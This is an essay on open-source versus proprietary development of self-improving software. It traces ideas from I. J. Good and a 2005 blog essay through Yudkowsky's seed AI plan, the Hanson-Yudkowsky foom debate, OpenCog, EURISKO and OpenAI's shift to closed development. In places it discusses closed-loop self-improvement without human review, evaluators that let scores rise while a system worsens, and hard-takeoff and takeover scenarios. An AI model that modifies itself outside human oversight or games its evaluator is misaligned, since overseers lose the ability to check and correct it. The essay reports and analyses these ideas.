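# Open-source versus proprietary development of self-improving software

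## The question, its terms and a forecast made in 2005

Self-improving software is a system whose output includes changes to the tools, code or model that it uses to make the next changes. People may be part of the system. Programmers who write a better programming tool and then use it to write the next one fit the definition, and so does an AI model that rewrites its own instructions unsupervised. In the mid-1960s, long before any software could carry out the idea, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which are then better at designing their successors. For most of the time since, self-improvement remained a subject of theory and science fiction. It is now a crowded field of engineering. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers 1,250 research papers on self-improvement from 2024 to mid-2026,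 and 74% of them date from 2026 alone, though the search favoured recent work.

Anyone who builds self-improving software has to decide who else may change it. A developer can publish the code and let anyone alter it, or a company can keep the code private and let only its own staff do so. The choice matters more than it does for ordinary software because a change made today can affect how fast later changes come, and a small lead may grow into a large one. *The Open Source Singularity* (2005), an essay on a personal blog, tentatively forecast that if law and economics stayed much as they were, the freedom to modify code would matter more in the long run than the larger resources of companies that own theirs.

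### What changes, and who checks the change

The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent as improving itself when it keeps something, such as a new tool or a written record of a skill, that changes the system it uses for later tasks. An agent is an AI model that works in a loop with tools and memory. If it edits some code and reruns a test twenty times but starts its next task unchanged, only its output has improved. Self-improvement becomes recursive when each gain makes further gains easier to find.

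Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide an agent into a trained model, θ, and a scaffold, Σ. The model amounts to a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model, including its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The agent at step t is the pair (θₜ, Σₜ), and self-improvement replaces θₜ with θₜ₊₁ or Σₜ with Σₜ₊₁, using what the agent has learned from its own experience. A change to the scaffold is usually quick to make and easy to undo. A change to the weights takes longer, but the gain is more stable and carries over to many tasks.

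Scaffold changes can also be cheap. *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that worked for 17 hours on the scaffold of Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, without changing the model itself. The work used about $50 of compute, the processing capacity needed to run experiments and to train and run models. The agent added better retries, better process handling and a way to detect when the model was stuck in a loop, and the number of tasks solved on a test of command-line work rose from 69 to 79 out of 89. The classic method for improving weights is STaR, in which the model writes out its reasoning on many problems, trains on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeats the process.

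The training code and the whole team of people and machines can also change, though neither fits neatly into the pair. The training code shapes every later model, and Chen and colleagues mention a system, POISE, that searches for new algorithms for training language models. The team matters in the case of EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s. It could rewrite its own rules of thumb, but it improved itself only if Lenat is counted as part of the system. Ren and colleagues recount that it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules.

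Chen and colleagues sort the papers they review by what is being improved. The largest group, 393 papers, concerns a system's behaviour in deployment, including changes to the scaffold and one-off revisions of an answer. Another 340 concern training a model on data or rewards that the model itself produced, and 139 concern automating AI research itself, which is where most work on training code falls. Sixty deal with theory, limits and safety. The remaining 318 concern the evaluator, the test or score that decides whether a proposed change is kept. Improvement can't be judged without an evaluator, and a poor one lets a system get worse while its scores rise. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers, which never accept a false result, as the best evaluators, followed by tests that run the code, learned judges and, last, the model's own confidence. Systems seem to improve most where the evaluator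 ranks highest, although Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

Another question is how much of the loop runs without people. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, as a programmer does when accepting or rejecting an assistant's code. With a human on the loop, the system selects changes using an automatic score, while people audit the results and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system proposes, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers describe systems with a human on the loop.

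Of the systems Chen and colleagues found, A-Evolve-Training comes closest to a closed loop. It ran all of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one, on a 30-billion-parameter model. Over four rounds and several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the scores and chose what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed 8th of roughly 4,000. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was reaching new highs while the external score stayed flat, and from then on it treated a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. The loop was still closed only within an objective and a range of options that people had set.

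How much of this counts as self-improvement depends on how strict the definition is. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that change the criteria of improvement as well as themselves, and almost nothing meets that standard. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) sets four conditions for its census of the field. The system must use evidence of its own performance to produce a modification, the modification must be to its own data, scaffold or weights, the next round must start from the modified system, and there must be a numerical result on a named benchmark. Forty-five systems from 2022 to August 2026 meet these conditions, and 31 of them work towards a target that a machine can check. Conditions like these suit a comparison of experiments, but they would exclude a company whose engineers use its own model to write the next one, and a worldwide community of programmers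 improving its shared tools. Because the contest between proprietary and open development is mostly between those two arrangements, the wide definition, which includes people, is more useful here.

The published record is also lopsided because frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, choose what to reveal. Chen and colleagues warn that this hides the most advanced part of the field. Cost may also limit how many papers appear on the more expensive kinds of research. Studying how a model revises its answers requires only paid access to a model. Studying training requires graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs. A system that automates research needs infrastructure and long runs, and for frontier results it needs compute on the scale of a large lab. The number of papers falls roughly in that order, though Chen and colleagues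 offer cost as only one of four possible reasons.

### Who may change what

Ownership has more grades than open and closed. The main arrangements differ in what they let an outsider do.

| Arrangement | What an outsider may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | Use, study, change and share the code | Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites |
| Copyleft | The same, on condition that changed versions stay open if distributed | The Linux kernel, under the GNU General Public License (GPL) |
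| Open weights | Run the trained model and train it further, often without the training code or data | The language models of the Chinese company DeepSeek |
| Rented model | Send queries over the internet for a fee, but not inspect or change the model | Anthropic's Claude |
| Proprietary software | Whatever the single owner permits, which rarely includes changing the code | Microsoft Windows |

The rows overlap because copyleft is a form of open source and a rented model is a form of proprietary software. Copyleft exists to stop a company from taking shared code, improving it and selling the result as its own. Its admirers think it also holds projects together. In a 2010 exchange on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, a correspondent told the futurist Ray Kurzweil that the "viral nature" of the GPL encourages people to work together, and that Linus Torvalds is famous because he released Linux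 under it. Copyleft's condition applies only when somebody distributes a changed version. A search company that runs an altered Linux on its own servers distributes no copies, so it does not have to share its alterations.

In Ren and colleagues' notation, a person who downloads open weights can change both θ and Σ, while a person who rents a model can change only Σ. The owner of a rented model can also raise its price, alter it or withdraw it. Both users may be unable to repeat the process that produced θ, since the training code and data often stay with the developer. Open weights therefore provide much less than open source in the older sense, where the published code was all anyone needed to rebuild the program.

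Code costs almost nothing to copy, but every run of an experiment costs money. A licence can give a project full legal freedom to change a model, yet the project may be unable to pay for the compute to test whether the change helped. A compute multiplier is a discovery that produces the same model with less compute. It is stated as a factor, so a training method that needs half the compute is a multiplier of 2. If its developer publishes the method, everyone's compute goes twice as far, rather than only the developer's.

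### The argument of the essay

Philip Dorrell probably wrote *The Open Source Singularity*, which is dated 18 September 2005. The evidence is circumstantial: in *The Superstimulus Hypothesis*, Dorrell discusses a theory of music on a website whose address follows the same naming pattern as the essay's blog.

The argument starts from the idea that if a technology can help improve itself, this feedback should accelerate its progress until it is as good as it can be. Futurists call this runaway progress a technological singularity. The most important technology is intelligence, because people invent with it, and they have long been adding to their own. Writing stores knowledge, printing copies it cheaply, the telegraph and telephone carry it, and calculating machines process it. A computer on the internet does all of these at once. Better storage and communication let people tell each other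 how to build things, and better calculation lets machines help with the inventing.

The essay's author expected the best near-term opportunities to come from people and computers together modifying software, including the software that people use to write software, whereas most writing on the subject waits for an artificial mind. A singularity might even arrive this way before any program was cleverer than a person, with ordinary people as parts of some larger intelligence. In the author's view, enthusiasts who had started open-source projects to build an AI directly, such as the AI Mind Project, had mistaken "the end for the means". Ruby on Rails, which had recently become famous, would probably do more to bring the singularity closer than any ambitious AI project, because programmers could use it at once to write other software. The self-improving system in this forecast is the whole team,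 the widest of the systems described above.

If progress consists of many people changing software, it depends on who is allowed to change it. Anyone may change open-source code, and may combine two open-source programs if their licences are compatible. Only the owner may change proprietary code, and two proprietary programs can be merged only if one company owns both or the owners agree to it. Open-source code can also reach more users sooner and draw improvements from more contributors. The author therefore concludes, cautiously, that an open-source singularity "may happen before any other kind".

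This argument is about speed, but people have also defended openness on other grounds. IEET's *Open the Future*, an essay by the futurist Jamais Cascio, argues that broad access to powerful tools could improve safety because millions of people could look for errors and dangerous side effects, much as open-source developers look for weaknesses in software. The 2005 essay hardly considers errors or misuse and is concerned instead with who ends up with the power.

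The argument for proprietary development is that it attracts more resources. Copyright lets owners control the use and distribution of their software, and so charge for it. It gives nothing directly to people who write open code, however valuable that code turns out to be, and open projects must find backers who expect no direct payment in return. The essay concedes that for many purposes the best available program was proprietary.

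The author nevertheless gives two reasons why open development should win in the end, heavily hedged with "I suspect, although I cannot be sure". The first is that owners restrict modification, while the process is defined by self-modification. An open program can be as modifiable as its developers know how to make it. Companies release software with elaborate restrictions on how customers may use it, and sometimes on which data it may process. Even among a company's own staff, the need to sell a coherent and reliable range of products limits who may change what. The second reason is that resources should matter less and less. Better tools make each further improvement easier and reduce the resources it needs, so the side with more resources loses its advantage.

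Governments could tilt the contest, and the essay considers how. They could disallow software patents, or provide an income to developers whose open-source work the public judged useful. Voters who understood what was at stake might well elect governments that did so. The author doubted that they would understand it in time, since most people did not know what a software patent was, or what "open source" meant, and the word "singularity" sounded like science fiction. This is why the forecast assumes that legal and economic conditions stay much as they were in 2005 until the event itself. The assumption comes from pessimism about public attention. It does not imply that policy would make no difference, and in fact it suggests the reverse: with different laws, the forecast would have to change. (Whether conditions did stay the same is a matter for later, along with the verdict on the forecast.)

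The outcome matters because it determines who collects the gains. Only an owner may modify proprietary code, so a proprietary singularity would very likely take place inside one company. The author also believed that there would be only one singularity, so whichever kind came first would be the only kind. Together, these premises imply an enormous concentration of wealth and power within a single firm. An open-source singularity would be a public process with no direct business model, so no small group would be positioned to collect the proceeds. The benefits would go to whoever used the software, which the author took to be everyone with a computer and broadband. This assumes that using the software costs next to nothing, which was reasonable for a website toolkit in 2005 but is a much larger assumption for a system that needs a building full of GPUs to train and many GPUs to run.

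### Three claims that the cases can test

A forecast about a singularity is hard to check before one occurs. But the reasoning depends on three claims about ordinary software development, each of which could be true or false in a particular project.

The claim that improvements cost less as tools get better seems easy to check, but it supports the essay's argument less than the essay suggests. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year, an open project spends $1 million, and each improvement costs $100,000. The company gets 1,000 improvements and the project gets 10. If better tools cut the cost to $10,000, the company gets 10,000 and the project gets 100. The ratio is unchanged, and the gap is ten times as large. In general, with budgets P and O and a common cost c, the ratio of improvements is (P/c) ÷ (O/c) = P/O, so a lower cost doesn't change it. The poorer side can catch up only if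 something other than money runs short, such as good ideas or room for further improvement, so that extra spending achieves little. It also matters whether the cost falls for everyone. If the company owns the best tool, its cost may fall while the project's stays the same, or the project may have to rent the tool at a price the company sets. A case therefore supports the essay only if costs fall and a poorly funded project closes the gap as a result.

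The essay claims that owners restrict modification and lose by doing so. Owners restrict it almost by definition, but whether they lose by it is in doubt. An owner can forbid every customer to touch the code and still let its own engineers, or its own models, change whatever they like. The restriction then harms the customers but may not slow the owner's rate of improvement at all. Supporting the claim requires an example of a company that improved more slowly than it could have, either because it shut out people who had useful changes to offer or because its own rules and its duties to customers got in the way of its staff. A company might also hold back for reasons unrelated to profit, such as thinking a release unsafe, and such a case would be little help in judging whether secrecy is bad for business.

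Open projects gain most from sharing. The essay expects outsiders who have the right to improve a project to do so, and one can check whether they did. Its account of who else gains is incomplete. It notes that programmers can use open-source applications to create proprietary ones, that some open licences permit inclusion in proprietary products, and that search companies may run open code behind services whose programs never leave their own computers. It even recommends writing tools that would help open-source developers more than proprietary developers, which makes sense only if ordinary open tools help both. Yet the essay leaves all of this out when it compares resources with freedom. A company can read what an open project publishes, take whatever the licence allows and add private work, while the project cannot see that private work. The company would then have its own money and much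 of the benefit of everyone else's freedom. Some help did go in the other direction. In 2005, an open-source developer could use Google's search engine free of charge to find libraries, snippets of code and the causes of error messages, but could not modify the search engine itself.

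## The Singularity Institute's open-source plan and the debate on sharing improvements

On 1 January 2000, five years before the 2005 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed bringing about a singularity through open-source development in a message titled *SITE* (2000). *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) sets out the proposal at book length, with far more practical detail than the essay, including budgets and patents. By April 2001 Yudkowsky had dropped the open-source part of the plan and argued for a private team instead, giving reasons for both positions.

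### An open core and a central project

The aim was a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, and use its added intelligence to do so again, until it passes human ability. Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target and would have preferred 2005. He expected nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, to produce at about that time weapons that could wipe out humanity, and he wanted the AI to come first. He thought a private effort probably couldn't move fast enough, so the work would have to spread as the Web had, with a small group supplying the core technology and the rest of the world supplying the content.

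The Singularity Institute planned an open-source core program called Aicore. It would handle general reasoning, such as planning, prediction and the search for better designs, and other programmers would add modules for particular subjects. For example, a developer who wanted a program to analyse a company's cash flow would write only the cash-flow module and use Aicore for the reasoning. A new programming language, Flare, would make programs easier for other programs to read and annotate.

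Yudkowsky expected companies to adopt Aicore to save money and to improve it for profit. By his figure, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, and an AI that helped people write, debug and maintain code would reduce that spending. Since the AI would specialise in source code, each commercial improvement would also bring it closer to understanding its own code. At a later stage, which he called the self-optimizing compiler, it would be able to translate any program, including itself, into Flare and then into fast machine code.

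Installed copies would also learn from one another through the Planetary AI Pool, Yudkowsky's name for a central store of methods that AIs had worked out for themselves. If one person's word processor found a useful shortcut, other people's word processors could download it and try it. The pool would apply a great deal of computing power, paid for by the users, to small improvements. Yudkowsky worried that it might collect all the easy gains in its first two days and then yield nothing of interest.

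Yudkowsky doubted that any of this would be enough, because an AI might tune its own code superbly and still never have a new idea. He therefore proposed a research project called Elisson, possibly run from one centre, which would turn the best version of Aicore into a seed AI. If Elisson made progress but needed a larger computer, the institute would quietly rent the best one available for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars. If that was still too small, the researchers would keep working until a better machine appeared. Yudkowsky had once meant to spread the final run across the internet, but gave this up partly because it offered regulators and protesters an obvious target. Anyone could therefore read and change the code that led up to the seed AI, but the institute would carry out the decisive run in private.

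Yudkowsky's main reason for openness was lack of money. He argued that a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, and that a group working alone would spend everything on a few simple algorithms and the tools to write them. Open source would bring in programmers and testers whom the institute couldn't afford to hire. He also argued that a sufficiently brilliant idea in an open project attracts the people who will build it, whereas a closed project has to pay somebody to build each one, which further drains its resources.

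Aicore also suited open source because it was infrastructure. Yudkowsky compared it to HTML and TCP/IP, the shared standards that underlie the Web. Many companies could build on Aicore, which would give each of them a reason to help fix it. He was content for the applications on top to be proprietary, since he wanted a profitable market.

Few volunteers would join at first, however, because they need a running program to work on. One or two part-time volunteers could write the first versions, but Yudkowsky preferred to pay full-time developers, who would probably be faster. He guessed that $100,000 would get the work started and that $300,000 would keep it going for at least three years, with one developer on Flare and himself on Aicore. He did not expect a substantial number of users for four years.

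The plan also addresses the risk of a fork, in which outsiders copy the code and develop it separately, as anyone may do with an open-source project. Yudkowsky thought that using the licence to keep control would only provoke a fork, so he relied on the design of the software instead. If a company added incompatible features to Flare, a modular structure should let the open project absorb them as another library.

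Patents worried him more, because a company that patented some algorithm necessary for thought could block the work for 20 years. His remedy was "patentleft", a counterpart to copyleft. Anyone who built a module on Aicore would automatically give open-source projects the right to use any patent covering that module. A company could still hide its algorithm in compiled code, as long as others were free to reinvent it. Patentleft only partly addressed the problem of companies that take open work and keep their additions to themselves, because it covered patents but not trade secrets.

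### Why a cheaper project went private

Yudkowsky later added a note at the head of the document, declaring much of it obsolete. He wrote that the Singularity Institute, founded in July 2000, "does not currently plan to develop via an open-source method". Instead, a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, and there might be no need for an AI industry at all. His reason was that a better understanding of seed AI might allow the institute to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. If the problem turned out to be harder than that, the open strategy would still serve as a fallback.

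The 2005 essay starts from nearly the same premise, that improvement is getting cheaper, but reaches the opposite conclusion. The essay compares two competing sides, whereas Yudkowsky asked whether a single project could pay for the whole job. Open development had been a way to get labour he couldn't buy, and he no longer needed that labour once the job seemed small enough for a few people.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a seed AI takes $50 million worth of work and the institute can raise $5 million. It then needs $45 million worth of outside help. If a better design cuts the job to $4 million, the institute can do it alone, but so can a group of volunteers who contribute $4 million worth of their time. The lower cost therefore helps small groups, whether open or closed. The choice between open and closed development probably depends on the drawbacks of openness. Yudkowsky had already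 listed several in the plan: severe disagreements about how minds should work, rival versions, and the labour of persuading users to follow each change of direction. A project that needs outside help will put up with these, while one that can manage without it has less reason to. The note, however, mentions only the saving in resources.

The estimate behind the change now looks doubtful. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of old predictions written about fifteen years after the debate described below, notes that in 2006 the institute was still seeking funds to build a self-improving AI. At the time of the debate, Yudkowsky thought that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996, could probably run a mind about as capable as a human one. According to the review, progress since 2012 has depended instead on ever larger amounts of compute, and the amount used in machine-learning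 runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. A design that needs little compute may still exist, but the field advanced by a route that neither a small private team nor the volunteers of the original plan could have afforded.

*Open Source AI* argues for open design on political grounds rather than speed or cost. It says transparency would set a cooperative tone for the coming public debate about AI and reassure people that they and the experts they trust had a part in the decisions. The paper calls the institute's political position puzzling and accuses its long-time leader of contempt for public opinion. Publishing the code would not have fully answered this objection, because even in the open version of his plan, Yudkowsky hoped for "no interference from politicians" and intended to keep the final run quiet.

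### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts and later material; "foom" is their word for such rapid self-improvement. Much of their disagreement was over whether improvements stay with the people or machines that make them. That question bears directly on open versus proprietary development, though neither man was mainly concerned with software licences.

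Hanson began by observing that one kind of tool can help to improve another, sometimes in a loop where A helps to improve B, B helps C, and C helps A. When the loop is short and the links are strong, the whole set can improve quickly for a while, but the gains usually run out. Hanson counted at most three such bursts in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

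He then imagined a company, UberTool, that had found a promising set of such tools. It might sell a few minor patents, but it would keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson didn't believe this would happen, and asked what evidence would persuade a venture capitalist that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding. UberTool is a pure case of the proprietary singularity described in the 2005 essay.

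The nearest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Long before most others, he understood that computers suited this purpose and foresaw a good deal of what the tools would look like. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 the team gave a demonstration to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco that included email, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen.

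The laboratory never pulled ahead of the rest of the industry. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson noted that its tools didn't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and he doubted that a preview of modern software would have helped much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. The small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and a closed group cuts itself off from most of that community.

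Yudkowsky explained the failure differently. He thought the feedback loop had been too weak, because better tools for handling documents didn't do enough to improve the minds of the people using them. He thought an AI that rewrote its own thinking would be different. The two explanations are compatible, and one laboratory isn't enough evidence to choose between them. Engelbart's case isn't a clean test of secrecy either, because his team showed its inventions to a large audience, whereas UberTool would keep its own largely secret, and loss of funding can end an open project as easily as a closed one. The case is evidence against the idea that a head start in self-improving tools is enough to win, but it is weaker evidence about whether keeping the tools secret would have helped.

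Hanson next listed factors that determine how far the best competitor outperforms the others, for any product from lawnmowers to AI. The gap widens when competitors have very different resources, when past wins help a firm win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when firms need inputs from one another, when information leaks, and when competitors share standards, which help a rival make sense of what leaks. Hanson attributed the relatively even spread of farming and industry mainly to information leaking more easily. He contrasted this spread with the origin of life, after which our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other.

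Leaks in both directions narrow the gap between two developers, but the gap widens if only the weaker one shares its work. Suppose a company makes ten improvements a year and a rival makes five, all different and equally useful. If nothing leaks, the company has twice as many to work with. If four-fifths of each side's improvements reach the other, the company has 14 and the rival 13. If the rival is instead an open project that publishes everything, while the company publishes nothing, the company has 15 and the project still has five. Hanson's argument therefore supports open development only to the extent that improvements get out of companies as well as into them, through publication, departing staff or products that competitors can study. Hanson's list also includes patents and other legal barriers, which can stop a competitor from using what it learns.

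Yudkowsky accepted the list and added two factors. He pointed out that the more competitors' designs differ, the more their results will vary and the less useful shared standards may be. He also thought it mattered how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. He focused mostly on these two factors and on the advantage that accumulates from past wins.

### Whether AIs can share what they learn

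A leaked improvement is useful only to someone who can fit it into a different system. Yudkowsky argued that this kind of transfer would be hard between AIs. The designs presented at a 2008 conference on general AI had so little in common that he found it difficult to imagine any two of them exchanging learned knowledge. There was no standard database of such knowledge that a programmer could buy and plug into a new system, and most programmers found it easier to let each system learn everything from scratch.

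He thought that a common design would only partly solve the problem. If two AIs each form their own concept of an apple when they first see one, and then build further ideas on that concept, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". Changes to an AI's source code would face the same barrier. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as saying that it is much easier for an AI to modify its own code than to sell the modification to a friend "written on different source code". Improvements would therefore stay where they were made, and their gains would compound there.

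Eight years earlier, his own plan had depended on this kind of exchange. The Planetary AI Pool was meant to hold concepts and rules of thumb that AIs had developed for themselves, and he had hoped the difficulty would be finding pieces that fitted together *well*. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the pool assumed that everyone was running Aicore, with a standard way to connect the pieces, whereas in 2008 he was describing a field with no common core. An open project like the one he had given up is one way to create such a core.

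Hanson argued in a reply called "Shared AI Wins" that almost every new technology first appears in a confusing variety of forms and then settles into one that later seems obvious. He said that imagined designs vary most, and that the people Yudkowsky met at conferences were visionaries, whereas commercial developers try much harder to follow standards and share sources. He added that an AI would need a lot of content as well as a good structure, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that can pool what they have built.

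In a closing post, Hanson took the crux to be the distinction between a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) and its content (the many small modular ones). If AIs improve mostly by adding content, and many developers share a common architecture, the whole field may grow very quickly while no single project gets far ahead. One project could get far ahead only if a few architectural insights were enormously powerful and came in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times (2²⁰), and Hanson thought that even this would be nowhere near enough to take over the world. He had looked for such a series of insights in AI research and found the same few architectural ideas repeatedly rearranged.

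Hanson's assumption fits today's systems better. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* calls him "the clear winner" on the exchange of learned content, since AI designs have converged on neural networks and to a large extent on a single type, the transformer. A better transformer helps with speech, text and images. A programmer can also take a network trained for one purpose and adapt it to another. Two image generators that were further trained in different ways from the same model can even be merged by averaging their weights, with sensible results. Downloadable weights are a fairly good answer to Yudkowsky's question of where one could find learned content to plug into a new system.

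The apple problem has also become less serious, for a reason neither debater emphasized. Agents built on language models keep many of their lessons as ordinary text or code in the scaffold, where a different model can read them. Those lessons may not help the other model as much as the first. A later section discusses relevant experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself.

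Common designs have largely removed the technical obstacle to sharing improvements that Yudkowsky described in 2008, but owners can still refuse to share. A programmer needs both sets of weights to average them, and the owner of a rented model releases neither its weights nor its training methods. Compatibility also helps closed laboratories, because the more alike all systems are, the more easily a closed laboratory can use whatever an open one publishes. Hanson was right that AIs would be similar enough to share improvements, but his conclusion that no project would get far ahead also requires owners to release their improvements or fail to keep them secret.

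He was much worse at judging which content would matter. He had praised Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts entered by hand, and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky dismissed it, and the review firmly favours his prediction because modern systems do not need Cyc.

### OpenCog and EURISKO

While the two men were arguing, Yudkowsky's institute was funding an open-source AI project called OpenCog. Led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, it aimed to give researchers a common platform "to build and share artificial intelligence programs". OpenCog began in 2008 with code released by Goertzel's company, Novamente, which already had an AI system called the Novamente Cognition Engine. The company had not moved entirely to open development. On 19 September 2008, with OpenCog well under way, a profile titled *Ben Goertzel* (2008) still described the company's engine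 as proprietary. One programmer who tried to contribute to OpenCog complained online that the code would not compile because Novamente hadn't released parts of it. If that was right, outsiders were allowed to change the program but could not yet run it.

OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, a copy of the project's home page from about 2009, lists the Singularity Institute as a founding sponsor and major source of funds. The institute paid for one full-time engineer and one part-time developer. Novamente supplied staff, and Google paid eleven students to work on the code in the summer of 2008. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky cited OpenCog as an example of something the institute did after critics said they wouldn't support an organisation that developed no code. He reported that the critics were no more impressed than before. He does not seem to have regarded the institute's support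 for OpenCog as a return to his old plan.

Three years later Goertzel described the choice between a small team and an open project in an interview, *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011). He said that he and "five or ten other guys locked in a basement" could do the work in principle, but he was developing OpenCog in the open with people around the world and trying to recruit more programmers. Most of the funding so far had come from commercial applications rather than pure research. The Hong Kong government and Novamente were jointly funding a two-year project there to produce an OpenCog character for a video game. Goertzel hoped to earn money for further research from a partnership with a game company.

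OpenCog had roughly the structure that Yudkowsky had sketched in 2000, with a shared core, modules that others could add, and applications to fund the work. It attracted sponsors and some volunteers, but the field later converged on the transformer rather than OpenCog's collection of reasoning methods. This is weak evidence against open development, since Novamente's closed engine fared no better. But it does suggest that a common platform attracts the rest of the field only if its core design works well enough for others to want it.

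One of Yudkowsky's guesses, about EURISKO, can be checked more directly. In the plan he called Douglas Lenat's program the best existing example of a seed AI, and remarked that if its source code were available, "there'd be a thousand programmers playing with it right now". EURISKO was known largely for designing fleets that won the national competition in the space-combat game Traveller two years in a row, even though the organisers changed the rules a week before the second contest. They then told Lenat that they would cancel the competition if he entered a third time. Alex_Altair, Dixon-Luinenburg and cubefox explain in a LessWrong encyclopedia entry that the program had a serious weakness, because somebody had to enter many new concepts and starting rules for each subject it tackled. Lenat began Cyc to supply that knowledge.

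Lenat kept EURISKO's code to himself, published papers that avoided the technical details, and said in later years that he had no copy. The code turned up in November 2023, a few months after his death. White_Flame (2023) recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat's thesis gave the file names of an earlier program, AM, and a search for those names led to his old files in a public archive of Stanford's computers. A password had protected the files while he was alive. Another programmer, seveno4, soon got EURISKO running with almost no changes on a revived version of its original programming system.

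There is no visible sign that a thousand programmers followed. The GitHub page for seveno4's *EURISKO* shows 13 recorded sets of changes and no formal releases. People can download and try the program without leaving a trace there, so the number of users is unknown. But White_Flame had already doubted that anyone would extend the code without completely redesigning it, because it was dense and often had no comments.

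Yudkowsky's guess was about programmers in 2000. By 2023 programmers had far more capable AI to experiment with, so the small response doesn't show that he was wrong. The effect of secrecy on EURISKO is more relevant to the 2005 essay. For about forty years only Lenat could improve the program, and no one improved it after he moved on to Cyc.

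## OpenAI's change from open to proprietary development

The Singularity Institute dropped its open-source plan when building an AI began to look cheaper than expected. OpenAI started in 2015 with a similar promise and far more money, but became a company that sells models after its founders decided the work would cost much more than they had thought. Its reasons are unusually well documented because Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued it in 2024, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' private emails public.

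### The promise of 2015

In its founding statement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company with no need to earn a financial return. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Musk, Sam Altman and other backers committed $1 billion, although the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

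The statement on OpenAI's website today calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on the day of the launch, includes a copy that reads "as is possible safely". If OpenAI removed the word "safely", it did so before the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the shorter wording six days later in *Should AI Be Open?*, a Slate Star Codex essay attacking the project.

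The essay also quotes the journalist Steven Levy's interview with Musk and Altman. Altman told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone and that people who repurposed it would not have to share the result, which amounts to open source without copyleft.

Rivalry with Google was part of the plan from the beginning. In May 2015, Altman told Musk in an email that he thought people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

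### Safety, money and competition

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, emailed Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger to the world. Musk forwarded the email to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court record.

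Sutskever took the essay to be about a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in an AI's ability. He argued that if a hard takeoff occurred and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup", less than an hour after Hassabis had written to him.

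Twenty-two days after the founding statement, at least two of the founders already regarded openness about the science as temporary, which is not what Altman had told Levy. They favored staying open at first to help with hiring and closing later for safety. Sutskever didn't mention money or say how to tell when AI was close enough for OpenAI to stop publishing.

OpenAI (2024) described its early funding needs in a public reply to Musk's lawsuit, so it had an interest in presenting events favorably. The founders had first planned to raise $100 million, and Musk urged them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless". The non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In early 2017, the founders estimated that the compute for a human-level AI might cost billions of dollars a year. Musk's emails support this part of the account.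 In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI, he told them that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

By late 2017 both sides wanted a for-profit company but disagreed about who would control it. According to a timeline that OpenAI published during the lawsuit, Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Sutskever and another founder, Greg Brockman, telling Musk in a reply that it was a bad idea to create a structure "where you could become a dictator". The founders had set out to stop Google from controlling AI alone, and within two years they worried about the same thing in their own organisation.

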